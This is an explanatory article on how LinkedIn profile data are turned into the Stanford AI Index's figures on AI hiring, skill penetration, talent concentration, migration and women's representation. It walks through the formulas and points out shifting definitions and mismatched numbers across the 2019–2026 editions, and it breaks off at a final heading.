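# LinkedIn Data in the Stanford AI Index

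## How LinkedIn profiles became AI Index data

The AI Index is an annual statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). It compiles figures on research papers, technical performance, investment, jobs and education, many of them from outside suppliers. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) lists its intended readers as policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. Each edition mostly covers the previous year, so the 2026 edition gives data for 2025.

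LinkedIn, the professional networking site, is one of the suppliers. It calls its combined data on members, companies, jobs, schools and skills the Economic Graph. In the slide deck *How AI is Changing the Workforce*, LinkedIn's chief economist put the graph at 1 billion members, 69 million companies, 14 million jobs and 41,000 skills (Kimbrough, 2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the membership at more than 1.3 billion.

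LinkedIn data appeals to the Index because hundreds of millions of people keep a public record of their jobs and skills on the site and update it themselves. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a member of the Index's steering committee, complained in MIT IDE's *2019 AI Report Tracks Profound Growth* that "we've been sorely lacking good data about basic questions", including AI's economic impact.

The Index's other big source on AI jobs is Lightcast, a labor-market data company that collects job postings from more than 51,000 websites. Lightcast counts a posting as an AI job if it mentions at least one of over 300 AI skills. Postings record what employers ask for, while LinkedIn profiles record who got the jobs and the skills those people list. The two sources need not agree from year to year, because a posting may go unfilled and an employer can hire without posting anything.

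Lightcast's data on job postings and LinkedIn's data on hiring sometimes move in opposite directions. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), Lightcast's data show AI jobs falling from 2.0% of US postings in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, while LinkedIn's data show US hiring of AI workers growing 5.7% relative to all hiring in 2023. Lightcast guessed that large AI employers had cut back their postings overall and that some had changed the mix of jobs they advertised. Amazon, for example, advertised a higher share of jobs for delivery drivers and packagers. Such changes would lower the AI share of postings without necessarily reducing the number of AI specialists who found work.

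### What each edition carried

LinkedIn figures have been in the Index since the 2019 edition at the latest. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) had a section on jobs and included the percentage of women among applicants for AI jobs. Shoham, Perrault and colleagues also acknowledged that the 2017 report had leaned heavily toward North America because the project had few global partners. The 2019 edition tracked three times as many data sets as the 2018 edition, and in it Perrault and colleagues thanked Guy Berger, Di Mo, Mar Carpanelli and Virginia Ramsey of LinkedIn.

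Carpanelli still appears in the 2026 appendix, credited alongside Rosie Hood and Akash Kaura for preparing LinkedIn's entry. Kaura prepared the 2024 entry with Murat Erer and Carl Shan, and LinkedIn now thanks Erer and Shan for helping to develop the methods.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) had two LinkedIn measures: an AI Hiring Index, which tracked growth in AI hiring since 2015–16, and AI skill penetration, the share of AI skills among the skills most typical of an occupation. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) kept the hiring index. By 2024, a year-over-year measure had replaced it, and the Index had added or was about to add three kinds of figures on AI workers: their share of all LinkedIn members (concentration), their moves between countries (migration) and the split between women and men (representation).

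| Edition | Main data year | LinkedIn measures | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2019 for hiring, 2015–18 for skills | AI Hiring Index; AI skill penetration by country, industry, gender and US state | |
| 2021 | 2020 | AI Hiring Index; AI skill penetration | |
| 2024 | 2023 | Relative AI hiring rate; AI skill penetration by country and gender; AI talent concentration; net AI talent migration | Hiring compared with the previous year and with all hiring; no industry or US state charts for skill penetration |
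| 2025 | 2024 | The 2024 measures and AI talent representation | Larger set of countries |
| 2026 | 2025 | The 2025 measures, with fastest-growing AI occupations and an AI skills diffusion index newly defined | Hiring averaged over 3 months instead of 12; skill penetration in the education chapter |

In 2026, the AI Index moved skill penetration out of the economy chapter but left the description of the method in the economy part of the appendix, so readers may look for it in the wrong place.

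That appendix also gives a sample sentence for each LinkedIn method, with a real-looking number, and several of these numbers are old. The 2026 samples give 24.7% for growth in relative AI hiring in the United States, 1.07 per 10,000 members for US net migration and 30.5% for the global share of women. All three match the 2024 data that *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Kariuki, 2025) charted. The samples appear to have been carried over from one edition to the next, so citing them as results for 2025 would be a mistake.

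### From a profile to a data point

A software engineer can add "PyTorch" and "deep learning" to the skills section of a profile without anyone testing the claim. LinkedIn matches such entries to a standard list, which had about 35,000 skills in the 2019 edition, 41,000 in 2024 and 2025, and 42,000 in 2026.

LinkedIn then groups the skills. For the 2019 edition, LinkedIn's staff seeded clusters by hand, and an algorithm placed other skills based on how often skills appeared together on profiles. The 2024 entry describes 249 skill groups, which LinkedIn's taxonomists derived by comparing the skills found in different industries. The 2025 and 2026 entries omit these groups and describe only the AI skills.

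Since 2023 LinkedIn has divided those AI skills into two groups. AI engineering skills, such as machine learning, TensorFlow and natural language processing, are for designing, building and running AI systems. AI literacy skills are for understanding and using such systems. The first literacy list had ten entries, including ChatGPT, Midjourney, GitHub Copilot and prompt engineering, and grew to 21 a year later.

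In the same revision, LinkedIn removed 17 entries from its older list of AI skills, including Pandas, Julia, graph theory, data structures and Alexa, and added several dozen, many related to generative models. Before then, LinkedIn counted a programmer who listed "data structures" as having an AI skill. Some of the difference between editions before and after the revision comes from the change in the list, but the published figures are not enough to determine how much.

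LinkedIn describes the two groups as mutually exclusive, but "generative AI" appears in both of the lists that Kariuki published. This is probably a mistake, but it affects one of the terms members are most likely to add. The engineering list is also broader than its name suggests. It includes "AI strategy" and "AI productivity" alongside variational autoencoders and support vector machines.

LinkedIn also sorts the job titles on profiles into standard occupations, about 15,000 in the 2024 edition and over 16,000 since. In 2024 it merged these into some 3,600 broader jobs that ignore seniority, so junior and senior data scientists are grouped together. LinkedIn counts an occupation as an AI job if the work requires AI skills, which it judges partly by how common those skills are among people in that occupation. Classification by job title therefore also depends on what members have typed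 into their profiles.

The last step decides whether the engineer counts as AI talent, the term behind most of the Index's LinkedIn figures. The rule has shifted:

- In the 2024 edition a member qualified by adding AI skills to the profile or by working in an AI job. The entry set no minimum number of skills.
- In the 2025 appendix the member needed at least two AI skills, or an AI job now or in the past.
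- In the 2026 appendix the two skills must be AI engineering skills. A member with at least one literacy skill counts separately, as "AI literate".

Requiring two skills narrows the group, while including people who once held an AI job widens it, so the shares of AI talent in the 2024 and 2025 editions aren't directly comparable. Even the strictest definition is fairly easy to meet. Under the 2025 list, a consultant who adds "AI strategy" and "AI productivity" to their profile has the two engineering skills without having built anything.

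The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, also publishes LinkedIn figures on its AI policy site, OECD.AI, but words the definition of AI talent differently. The site's methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, defines AI talent as LinkedIn members in an AI job, without mentioning skills, but includes skills when it explains migration.

The documentation only partly specifies which skill group each measure uses. Under the 2026 rule, measures that count AI talent, including concentration, representation, hiring and migration, use AI engineering skills and AI jobs. The OECD.AI note explicitly excludes literacy skills from the migration measure. The lists of top and fastest-growing skills cover both groups. For skill penetration, LinkedIn refers only to "the AI skill group", which could mean either or both. The new diffusion index, which measures how far AI skills have spread among members,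 exists for each group, but its sample sentence starts with AI engineering and ends with a figure for literacy skills, so it doesn't help distinguish the two.

### Who is missing

The data leave out anyone without a LinkedIn profile. They also miss a machine learning researcher who has a profile but has never filled in the skills section, unless the job title shows the work. They also include people with little AI training, since a job seeker has good reason to list a fashionable skill after a short course. Kariuki warned that access to the site and professional, social and regional culture all affect how members use it.

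LinkedIn profiles also lag behind members' careers. Zeki, another supplier of talent data to the 2026 edition, draws on the open web and has the same problem, because people put off updating their profiles after layoffs and career breaks. To fill the gap, Zeki carries a person's last known country and employer sector forward to the present. LinkedIn's hiring rate counts a new job only if the member adds the employer in the same period that the job began, so it excludes late updates.

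LinkedIn's coverage differs greatly between countries, so for years the company set minimums for including a country. In the 2019 edition, a country needed LinkedIn members equal to roughly 40% of its labor force and at least ten AI workers in any given month. Twenty-five countries and regions qualified. Stanford HAI also included China and India, which fell below the threshold, because of their growing weight in the world economy, but noted that the picture for them might be less complete. The 2024 entry kept the 40% threshold, set the other minimum at ten AI hires a month, and listed India as the only exception.

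The 2025 and 2026 entries list the same 48 countries and regions and state no threshold. The 2025 chapter still cautions that LinkedIn covers a lower portion of the labor force in Hungary, Indonesia, India and South Korea, so readers should treat findings about them with particular care. The 2024 chapter had said the same of India and South Korea. Both countries have ranked highly, with India first for hiring in the 2025 edition and South Korea third for AI talent concentration in the 2024 edition.

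Low coverage most distorts figures that use LinkedIn membership as the denominator. Suppose two countries each have 100 million workers, of whom 100,000 (0.1%) work in AI and are all on LinkedIn. In one country, 80 million workers have profiles, so AI talent makes up 0.125% of members. In the other, only 10 million do, mostly office workers in large cities, so the figure is 1%. Low coverage distorts growth rates less, provided that the kind of people on the site doesn't change much from year to year.

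Mainland China no longer appears in the AI Index's LinkedIn data. The 2019 edition included it for hiring and skills, but not in comparisons of women and men, because LinkedIn had gender data on fewer than 66% of its members there. It was also among the 14 countries in the 2021 edition's hiring chart. The LinkedIn charts in the 2024 edition and the country lists in the 2025 and 2026 editions include Hong Kong but not mainland China. LinkedIn gives no reason in those entries. LinkedIn-based rankings of countries by AI talent in these three editions therefore omit one of the largest AI workforces in the world.

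### Checks against official statistics

LinkedIn defends the data by saying that it aims for accurate statistics while protecting members' privacy, and that it publishes only anonymous totals that pass quality thresholds. Those thresholds guard against identifying individuals and against very small samples, but they don't correct for the absence of people who aren't on the site.

Stanford HAI offered firmer support in a 2019 footnote, which credits LinkedIn's hiring rate with "a strong track record" in the United States of tracking two official series, job openings in the government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey and orders for core capital goods. This is useful evidence that hires on LinkedIn rise and fall with the US economy. But it covers all hiring in one country where LinkedIn is widely used, so it can't show that the site counts AI workers correctly there, let alone in Indonesia.

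The 2019 edition also presented LinkedIn's hiring growth alongside job postings from Burning Glass Technologies, a forerunner of Lightcast. In Singapore, where AI hiring grew fastest in LinkedIn's data, AI jobs rose from 0.1% of postings in 2012 to 1.7% in 2019. In the United States they rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. The agreement between two independent sources is some evidence that the direction is right, but almost any measure of AI activity was rising in those years. The disagreement over 2023 is a harder test of the data.

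Lightcast estimates, from its own comparison with the same government survey, that its postings represent over 99% of US labor demand. It says it mainly misses jobs at small businesses that advertise with a sign in the window and jobs filled through union hiring halls. LinkedIn's entries in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions have no such comparison for AI talent. They instead cite a 2018 methodology paper that Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski wrote for the World Bank and LinkedIn, which includes validation results for the jobs, skills and migration data. The paper came out five years before LinkedIn split its AI skills into engineering and literacy, so it can't have tested the definition of AI talent that the Index uses now.

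## Measuring AI hiring and AI skills

The AI Index uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate how fast employers are hiring AI workers and how common AI skills are within occupations. Both figures are ratios, so a country's score can change because of events outside AI or outside the country.

### The hiring formula

The overall hiring rate is the share of LinkedIn members in a country who started with a new employer in a given period, leaving out those who updated their profiles late. The AI hiring rate applies the same method to AI talent alone. Kariuki sets out how LinkedIn combines the two rates into the relative AI hiring rate:

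1. For each month, LinkedIn calculates the AI hiring rate in the country.
2. It divides that by the country's overall hiring rate.
3. It calculates how much this ratio has changed since the same month a year earlier.
4. It averages these year-over-year changes over the last 12 months.

Suppose that 2.4% of a country's AI talent starts a new job each month, both last year and this year, while the overall hiring rate falls from 2.0% to 1.6%. The ratio of AI hiring to overall hiring rises from 1.2 (2.4 divided by 2.0) to 1.5 (2.4 divided by 1.6), so the measure shows 25% growth even though the AI hiring rate has not changed.

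The 25% also differs from the gap between the two growth rates. AI hiring didn't change and overall hiring fell by 20%, so that gap is 20 percentage points. The 2026 edition titles its charts "AI vs. overall hiring rate growth", which makes the two figures easier to confuse.

In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI called the measure "an indicator of AI hiring vibrancy". That description fits a country where AI hiring is booming, but not the one in the example, where AI workers only avoided a hiring slump. Readers also need the overall hiring rate to distinguish these cases, and the Index's hiring charts don't show it.

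Overall hiring differs a lot between countries. In LinkedIn data published by the World Economic Forum (2026), hiring was 20–35% below pre-pandemic levels in advanced economies but 40% above them in India. These figures use a pre-pandemic baseline, so they don't fit into a year-over-year formula, but they suggest that AI hiring has had to grow faster in India than in advanced economies to show the same growth in the Index. If overall hiring in India grew by 20% in a year and AI hiring by 25%, the Index would show growth of only about 4%.

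Under the published definition, LinkedIn also classifies the member rather than the new job, so a machine learning engineer who leaves to manage a restaurant apparently still counts as an AI hire. The definition is unclear about whether LinkedIn divides AI hires by the number of AI workers, as the example above assumes, or by the number of all members. If LinkedIn uses all members, the ratio is AI workers' share of all hires, and it would rise whenever more members listed AI skills, even if AI workers changed jobs no more often.

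The AI Hiring Index in the earliest editions compared AI hiring with its own level in a base period and ignored other hiring, so it would have shown no change in the example. It also accumulated growth over several years, so a country could keep a high score long after a boom had ended. The relative measure replaced it between the 2021 and 2024 editions, so Singapore's first place in the 2019 edition isn't comparable with a lead on the new measure.

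### Hiring results from 2023 to 2025

The figures below come from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions. The median for each edition covers every country or region charted, which was 28 in 2024, 47 in 2025 and 46 in 2026.

| Relative AI hiring rate, change on previous year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 16.8% | 33.4% | 4.4% |
| United States | 5.7% | 24.7% | 9.0% |
| Indonesia | not charted | 16.6% | 31.7% |
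| Hong Kong | 28.8% | 20.8% | 9.9% |
| Singapore | 18.9% | 25.0% | 7.8% |
| Germany | 0.2% | 9.1% | 7.8% |
| Sweden | 7.4% | 19.1% | −11.6% |
| Estonia | not charted | 17.4% | −20.3% |
| Median | 6.9% | 18.4% | 8.3% |

The leader changed each year, from Hong Kong to India to Indonesia. India dropped from first place in 2024 to 34th of 46 in 2025. Of the 15 countries with the highest growth in 2024, only Canada and Romania were in the top 15 a year later.

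India's AI hiring ratio kept rising, but its growth rate dropped from 33.4% to 4.4%. Compounding the two years gives growth of about 39% for India, 36% for the United States and 54% for Indonesia. These figures are rough because the method changed between the two years, but they show how much a single year's ranking can leave out. Six countries, including Iceland, Slovenia and Lithuania, had negative figures in 2025. AI hiring may still have grown in those countries, but by less than hiring in general.

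Most countries shared some of the slowdown, since the median fell by more than half. The United States went from well above the median to just above it, and India's fall was much steeper.

The change of method probably also explains some of the movement. According to the appendix that Stanford HAI published in 2026, LinkedIn now averages over three months instead of 12. If AI hiring outgrew overall hiring by 12% for nine months and then matched it for three, the old average would be 9% and the new one zero. The published 2025 figures may therefore describe only a few months of the year. The stricter 2026 definition of AI talent may also have contributed. Following one country's line in the 2026 edition's chart for 2018–25, which LinkedIn presumably drew with a single method, is safer than comparing numbers from different editions.

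The AI hiring rate is noisier in small countries. At the 2024 edition's minimum of ten AI hires a month, three extra hires raise the rate by 30%. This could explain some of the swing in Estonia's figures, or in Slovenia's, which fell from 28.2% to −5.3%. Indonesia isn't small, but LinkedIn covers less of its labor force, so its first-place ranking is also uncertain.

Sweden's figures are harder to explain. Its LinkedIn ratio fell by 11.6% in 2025, while the AI share of Swedish job postings in Lightcast's data more than doubled, from 1.3% in the 2025 edition to 2.8% in the 2026 edition. Lightcast has revised its older counts, as Stanford HAI notes, so some of that rise may not be real. Employers may also have advertised AI jobs that they hadn't yet filled, or other hiring may have recovered faster than AI hiring. The published data aren't enough to determine which of these explanations is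 correct.

### LinkedIn's other hiring figures

LinkedIn also publishes AI hiring figures outside the Index, and these can differ widely from the Index's own. Kimbrough's 2025 slides show US hiring of AI engineering talent growing 27% relative to overall hiring, with California at 33% and Minnesota at 19%. The Index reports 24.7% for 2024 and 9.0% for 2025. The slides give the period only as "since last year", so it is hard to tell which Index figure to compare with the 27%.

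The gap is wider for India. LatestLY's *Hiring Surge in India* (2026) reported that AI engineering hiring there had grown 59.5% year over year, the fastest in the world, according to LinkedIn's AI labor market update for April 2026. The Index's figure for 2025 was 4.4%.

The two figures cover different periods. The Index also divides by overall hiring, while the 59.5% appears to be growth in AI engineering hiring alone. That division is unlikely to explain the gap by itself, because overall hiring in India would need to have grown by about 53% if both figures described the same hires over the same year. The 59.5% may also be growth in the number of hires rather than in a hiring rate. If the number of AI engineers on LinkedIn grew by 40%, for instance, a 59.5% rise in hires would mean a rise of only 14% in hires per engineer.

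The 59.5% figure may not measure hires. *AI engineering hiring in India jumps 59.5 pc*, from the news agency IANS, described it as growth in job postings, though the headline refers to hiring. Growth in postings would be weak evidence of how many people found work. Until LinkedIn's definition is clear, the figure isn't good evidence that the Index's measure has rebounded.

### How LinkedIn scores AI skills

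To calculate AI skill penetration, LinkedIn starts with the skills that members in an occupation have added to their profiles since 2015. It weights these skills using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which raises a skill's rank if many people in the occupation list it and lowers it if people in other occupations often list it too. Without this weighting, a skill like Microsoft Word could rank high in an occupation even though people in almost every office job list it.

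Suppose 30% of accountants list Word and 10% list tax auditing. If 30% of all members list Word but hardly anyone outside accounting lists tax auditing, tax auditing will rank higher. LinkedIn keeps the top 50 skills and calls them the occupation's "skills genome".

LinkedIn can build the same list for an industry. In the US technology, information and media industry in 2024, the top ten skills included artificial intelligence (third), large language models (seventh) and generative AI (tenth). Python came fourth, but it isn't on the list of AI skills that Kariuki published, so it doesn't count toward the score even when people use it for AI work.

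AI skill penetration is the share of the 50 that are AI skills. If engineers have four AI skills among their 50, penetration is 4 divided by 50, or 8%. To compare countries, LinkedIn averages this share over a country's occupations and divides it by the global average for the same occupations. Take a country with three occupations:

| Occupation | AI skill penetration in the country | Global AI skill penetration |
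|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 8% | 4% |
| Market analysts | 4% | 2% |
| Nurses | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 4% | 2% |

The country's relative AI skill penetration is 4% divided by 2%, or 2. AI skills make up twice as large a share of the characteristic skills in the country's occupations as in the same occupations worldwide.

The percentages are shares of a list of skills, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that 2% of workers have AI skills, or that twice as many workers have them as elsewhere. A skill counts the same whether it ranks first or fiftieth on the list. Members add the skills themselves, so the score doesn't measure ability.

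Comparing like occupations stops a country from scoring highly just because it has many data scientists. But it also prevents the score from showing the size of a country's AI workforce. The appendix mentions no weighting by the size of each occupation. If there is none, an occupation with 500 members affects the average as much as one with 500,000.

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI describes India's score more loosely, saying that AI skills appear in profiles "at almost three times the global average". Readers could easily think this means Indian members are three times as likely to list an AI skill, which the method doesn't measure.

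### Why the skill scores don't form a trend

India and the United States have taken the top two places in each of the last three editions, but they have swapped places twice.

| Relative AI skill penetration | 2015–23 (2024 edition) | 2015–24 (2025 edition) | 2015–25 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2.75 | 2.51 | 2.95 |
| United States | 2.22 | 2.63 | 2.02 |
| Germany | 1.90 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
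| United Kingdom | 1.63 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| Canada | 1.67 | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Israel | 1.63 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| Brazil | 1.21 | 1.31 | 1.48 |

One more year of data is unlikely to explain these swings, because each edition counts skills from 2015 onward. If the US score were a simple average over the years, even a score of zero in 2025 would have lowered it only from 2.63 to 2.39. The actual calculation is different, and recent years may weigh more because members have been adding so many AI skills, but 2025 would still have to be an extraordinary year to lower the score to 2.02.

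The 2025 edition's figures look out of line with those in the editions before and after it. Of the eleven countries that appear in the main chart of all three editions, nine, including India, scored lower in the 2025 edition than in the previous one and then rose in the next. The United States rose and then fell, and Brazil rose both times.

The appendices offer no explanation. The 2025 and 2026 entries document no change of method and describe skill penetration in almost the same words, with the same starting year, the same 50 skills and the same division by a global average.

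Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, Israel's score rose by 59% and Germany's by 39%, while the US score fell by 23%. A different global average should move all scores in roughly the same direction, so something else probably changed, such as the list of AI skills or the set of occupations. LinkedIn says it refreshes its skill groups periodically, but its 2026 entry doesn't reprint the list of AI skills, so outsiders can't check whether it changed.

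In the 2025 edition, the overall US score of 2.63 is higher than the separate scores for American men (2.39) and women (1.71), and India's overall score is also higher than its scores for men and women. An overall score would normally lie between the two. The main chart and the chart by gender may use different benchmarks or occupations, although leaving out members of unknown gender could also have this effect.

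For these reasons, the scores don't show that American workers lost AI skills in 2025 or that German workers gained them. They are more useful for rough comparisons within one edition. In the 2026 edition, India's lead over Germany is large, while the difference between Canada's 1.54 and the United Kingdom's 1.55 is too small to matter.

### A separate measure of growth

LinkedIn's new AI skills diffusion index is better suited to measuring change over time. It tracks the share of members in a country who list at least one AI skill, adjusts it for the variety of skills they list, and compares the result with an early baseline for the same country.

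In most countries, the index for AI literacy skills has grown much faster than the one for AI engineering skills. The literacy index reached about 458 in the US and 382 in India in 2025. These numbers are large partly because hardly anyone listed these skills at the start. If one member in 100,000 did so at the baseline, a 458-fold rise would still leave the share below 0.5%, ignoring the adjustment for variety. The index measures growth from each country's own starting point, so a country with a high index may still have fewer members with AI skills than a country with a low index.

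Engineering skills have grown quickly in the United Arab Emirates, Chile and South Africa, but more slowly in the United States and India. In 2025, "AI agents" was the fastest-growing engineering skill in the United States, followed by "AI productivity" and "AI strategy". The last two can qualify a consultant as AI talent, and the consultant's next job then counts as an AI hire.

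## Measuring where AI workers are, where they move and how many are women

LinkedIn also uses profiles to estimate where AI talent lives, where it moves and how many of these people are women. In the 2026 edition, AI talent means members who list at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job. Each measure compares this group with a different baseline, so a country can rank high on one and low on another.

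### AI talent concentration

LinkedIn calculates AI talent concentration as the percentage of its members in a country who are AI talent. Israel had the highest concentration in 2025, at 2.1%, followed by Singapore at 1.8% and Luxembourg at 1.6%, according to Stanford HAI.

The United States isn't in the top 15 countries for AI talent concentration. The appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* gives its concentration as 0.88%. Yet the US has more AI talent than any other country, according to Zeki data in the report's research chapter. A small country can rank above a large one on concentration even when the large one has far more specialists in total.

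The figures jumped between the 2024 and 2025 editions:

| AI talent concentration | 2023 (2024 edition) | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1.13% | 1.98% | 2.10% |
| Singapore | 0.88% | 1.64% | 1.82% |
| Luxembourg | 0.74% | 1.44% | 1.60% |
| Ireland | 0.55% | 1.11% | 1.31% |
| South Korea | 0.79% | 1.06% | 1.05% |
| Canada | 0.45% | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Eleven countries were in the top 15 in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Their concentrations rose by between 34% (South Korea) and 107% (Canada), supposedly in one year. Israel's rose by only 6% the year after.

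Most of the jump probably came from the change in who counts as AI talent. The new minimum of two skills should have lowered the figures, so counting people who had once held an AI job, or changing the list of AI skills, must have raised them by more.

The published growth rates support this explanation. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI reports that Canada's concentration had grown 188% since 2016, to 0.45%, which implies 0.16% in 2016. The 2025 edition reports growth of 166% since 2016, to 0.93%, which implies 0.35% in 2016. LinkedIn evidently recalculated earlier years too, and more than doubled Canada's 2016 figure.

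The base year also affects the reported growth. India's concentration had grown by 252% since 2016 in the 2025 edition, but by 120% since 2019 in the 2026 edition. The later figure is lower because it leaves out the growth between 2016 and 2019. India's concentration was 1.01% in 2025, so growth of 120% puts it at about 0.46% in 2019. It was about 0.9% in 2024, judging by the separate figures for women and men, so growth of 252% puts it at about 0.26% in 2016. If the two editions are comparable, India's concentration grew by just over 20% a year from 2016 to 2019 and by about 14% a year after that.

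Changing the base year can also change how countries rank. The United Arab Emirates ranked 14th for growth since 2016 in the 2025 edition, and first for growth since 2019 in the 2026 edition.

The 2026 chapter also states that concentration grew by at least 75% in every country in the sample. This seems to be a misreading of the chart, which shows only the 15 countries where concentration grew fastest. Turkey had the slowest growth of those 15, at 75%, so growth was presumably lower in the countries left out.

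### Net AI talent migration

LinkedIn records a move when a member changes the location on their profile. To calculate net AI talent migration, it takes the AI talent arriving in a country, subtracts the AI talent leaving, divides the result by the country's LinkedIn membership at the end of the year, and multiplies by 10,000. The data start in 2019 and come from a partnership between LinkedIn and the World Bank.

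LinkedIn divides by membership because raw counts would mostly reflect how many people in each country use the site. The Index doesn't publish membership by country, so readers can't convert the rates into numbers of people. Suppose Luxembourg had 400,000 members and the United States had 200 million. A rate of 5.23 would then mean a net gain of about 210 people for Luxembourg, and a rate of 1.22 would mean a net gain of about 24,000 for the United States.

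This partly explains why small countries top the table. A few hundred arrivals are enough to give Luxembourg a high rate. Also, only moves across national borders count as migration, so an engineer who moves 50 kilometers from France to Luxembourg is counted, while one who moves from New York to California isn't.

Net AI talent migration is measured per 10,000 LinkedIn members rather than relative to existing AI talent, which also affects the ranking. Luxembourg ranks first with a net inflow of 5.23, but AI talent already makes up 1.6% of its members, or 160 per 10,000, so the inflow adds about 3% to its AI workforce. The United Arab Emirates ranks second with 4.40, but AI talent makes up only about 0.7% of its members, so the inflow adds about 6%.

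The method misses some moves. A researcher who emigrates without updating their profile is still counted in the old country, and someone who joins LinkedIn only after moving is never counted as an arrival. The documentation says LinkedIn considers members who have AI skills or AI jobs "at time 't'", but doesn't specify whether that is before or after the move. A student who arrives in the United States for a master's degree and adds machine learning to their profile a year later may therefore not be counted.

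A net figure also doesn't show how much movement there is. If two countries have the same number of LinkedIn members, one with 10,000 arrivals and 9,900 departures gets the same score as one with 100 arrivals and no departures.

The wider definition of AI talent also raised these rates. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Luxembourg's rate rose from 3.67 to 8.92 and the US rate from 0.40 to 1.07. Under the wider definition, LinkedIn counts more of the people who move as AI talent, while total membership stays the same.

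### Two sets of migration figures for 2025

The 2026 edition charts net AI talent migration twice, in a ranking of the top 15 countries and in a set of line graphs covering 2021–25. Both are supposed to show the rate per 10,000 members in 2025, but the numbers differ.

| Net AI talent migration per 10,000 members | 2024 (2025 edition) | 2025, ranking | 2025, line graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | 8.92 | 5.23 | 7.76 |
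| United Arab Emirates | 4.13 | 4.40 | 6.52 |
| Ireland | 2.17 | not in top 15 | 2.48 |
| United States | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.92 |
| Canada | 0.95 | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| South Korea | −0.36 | not in top 15 | −0.35 |
| India | −1.55 | not in top 15 | −1.28 |
| Israel | −2.10 | not in top 15 | −1.01 |

The two charts in the 2025 edition match to two decimal places, so the mismatch is new. Ireland's absence from the ranking is especially odd, because its value of 2.48 in the line graphs would put it fourth.

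A different membership count can't explain the gap. Canada's rate is about 17 times as high in the ranking as in the line graphs, while Germany's is less than a sixth as high (0.17 against 1.09) and Australia's is almost the same (1.79 against 1.77). Neither chart repeats the figures for 2024. The charts may cover different months or use different definitions of AI talent, but the edition includes no explanation.

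The chapter's text quotes the ranking. A later version of the full report reprints both charts unchanged, and Stanford HAI does not explain the difference beside them or in the LinkedIn appendix. The best place to look for an explanation is the raw data behind the charts, which Stanford HAI publishes. Until the difference is explained, anyone quoting a 2025 figure should name the chart it came from.

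In both charts, Luxembourg ranks first, the United Arab Emirates ranks second, and the United States gains AI talent. India, Israel and South Korea lose AI talent in the line graphs, which fits their absence from the ranking.

But it is unclear from the charts whether the United States did better or worse than the year before. Its rate was 1.07 in 2024, and it then rose by 14% according to the ranking but fell by 14% according to the line graphs. Canada had a healthy inflow according to one and almost none according to the other.

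### Zeki's figures for the United States

The research chapter of the 2026 edition shows a much worse trend for the United States. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. These percentages imply that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 11 moved in the last year and 55 in the year before, so about half of the decline happened in the last year.

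Neither LinkedIn figure shows a fall close to 80%, but the two sources count different things. Stanford HAI describes Zeki's figure as covering arrivals, while LinkedIn's is arrivals minus departures. LinkedIn's figure can therefore stay positive after a sharp fall in arrivals if fewer people also leave.

The two datasets also cover different groups. The chapter presents Zeki's data under the heading "AI Authors and Inventors", which suggests people with a public record of research or technical work. LinkedIn's group is much broader and includes anyone who lists two AI engineering skills. If 20,000 AI workers move to a country each year and 1,000 of them are researchers, an 80% fall among the researchers would reduce total arrivals by only 4%.

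Zeki's data probably also misses some moves in the latest year, because it carries forward people's last known country. This could exaggerate the 80% fall, but the decline since 2017 is based partly on older moves, which Zeki has had more time to find. LinkedIn's data has a similar delay, but late updates reduce its counts of both arrivals and departures.

Most likely, fewer leading researchers are moving to the United States while the country still gains AI workers overall. LinkedIn's figures are consistent with Zeki's but too broad to confirm them.

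### Three measures of women in AI

The Index uses LinkedIn data to compare women and men in three ways:

- **AI talent representation** is the share of AI talent who are women.
- **AI talent concentration by gender** is the share of female members who are AI talent, and the same for male members.
- **Relative AI skill penetration by gender** compares how common AI skills are among the typical skills of women and men in the same occupations.

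Women made up 30.5% of AI talent worldwide in 2024, and Kariuki found that this share had barely changed since 2016. In the United States, the share was 34.3% in 2025. Among the 41 countries and regions that Stanford HAI charted that year, Romania had the highest share, at 42.0%, and Brazil the lowest, at 23.4%.

AI talent has grown quickly while women's share of it has stayed flat, so the number of women in the field must have grown about as fast as the number of men.

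The share of women was higher in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 edition in all of those 41 places except France, typically by about one percentage point. This could be a small real improvement, but LinkedIn tightened its definition to require engineering skills, so comparing the two editions isn't a reliable way to find a trend.

Zeki's data gives results similar to LinkedIn's for the three countries that the research chapter highlights. In Saudi Arabia, women are 32.3% of AI researchers and developers in Zeki's data and 33.2% of AI talent on LinkedIn. The figures are 30.1% and 32.3% for Australia, and 29.6% and 32.7% for Canada. The two companies collect their data differently, so the similar results support the rough size of the gender gap.

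Representation depends partly on how many women use LinkedIn. The last column below is estimated from the other three and covers only members to whom LinkedIn has assigned a gender.

| 2025 | Women's share of AI talent | Female members who are AI talent | Male members who are AI talent | Women's estimated share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 42.0% | 0.53% | 0.81% | 53% |
| United States | 34.3% | 0.59% | 1.12% | 50% |
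| Saudi Arabia | 33.2% | 0.76% | 0.48% | 24% |
| India | 30.6% | 1.09% | 1.04% | 30% |
| Israel | 26.4% | 1.78% | 3.15% | 39% |

Two countries can rank in opposite order on these measures. Women are a much smaller share of AI talent in Israel than in Romania, but an Israeli woman on LinkedIn is more than three times as likely as a Romanian woman to be AI talent.

### Why India's figures point in different directions

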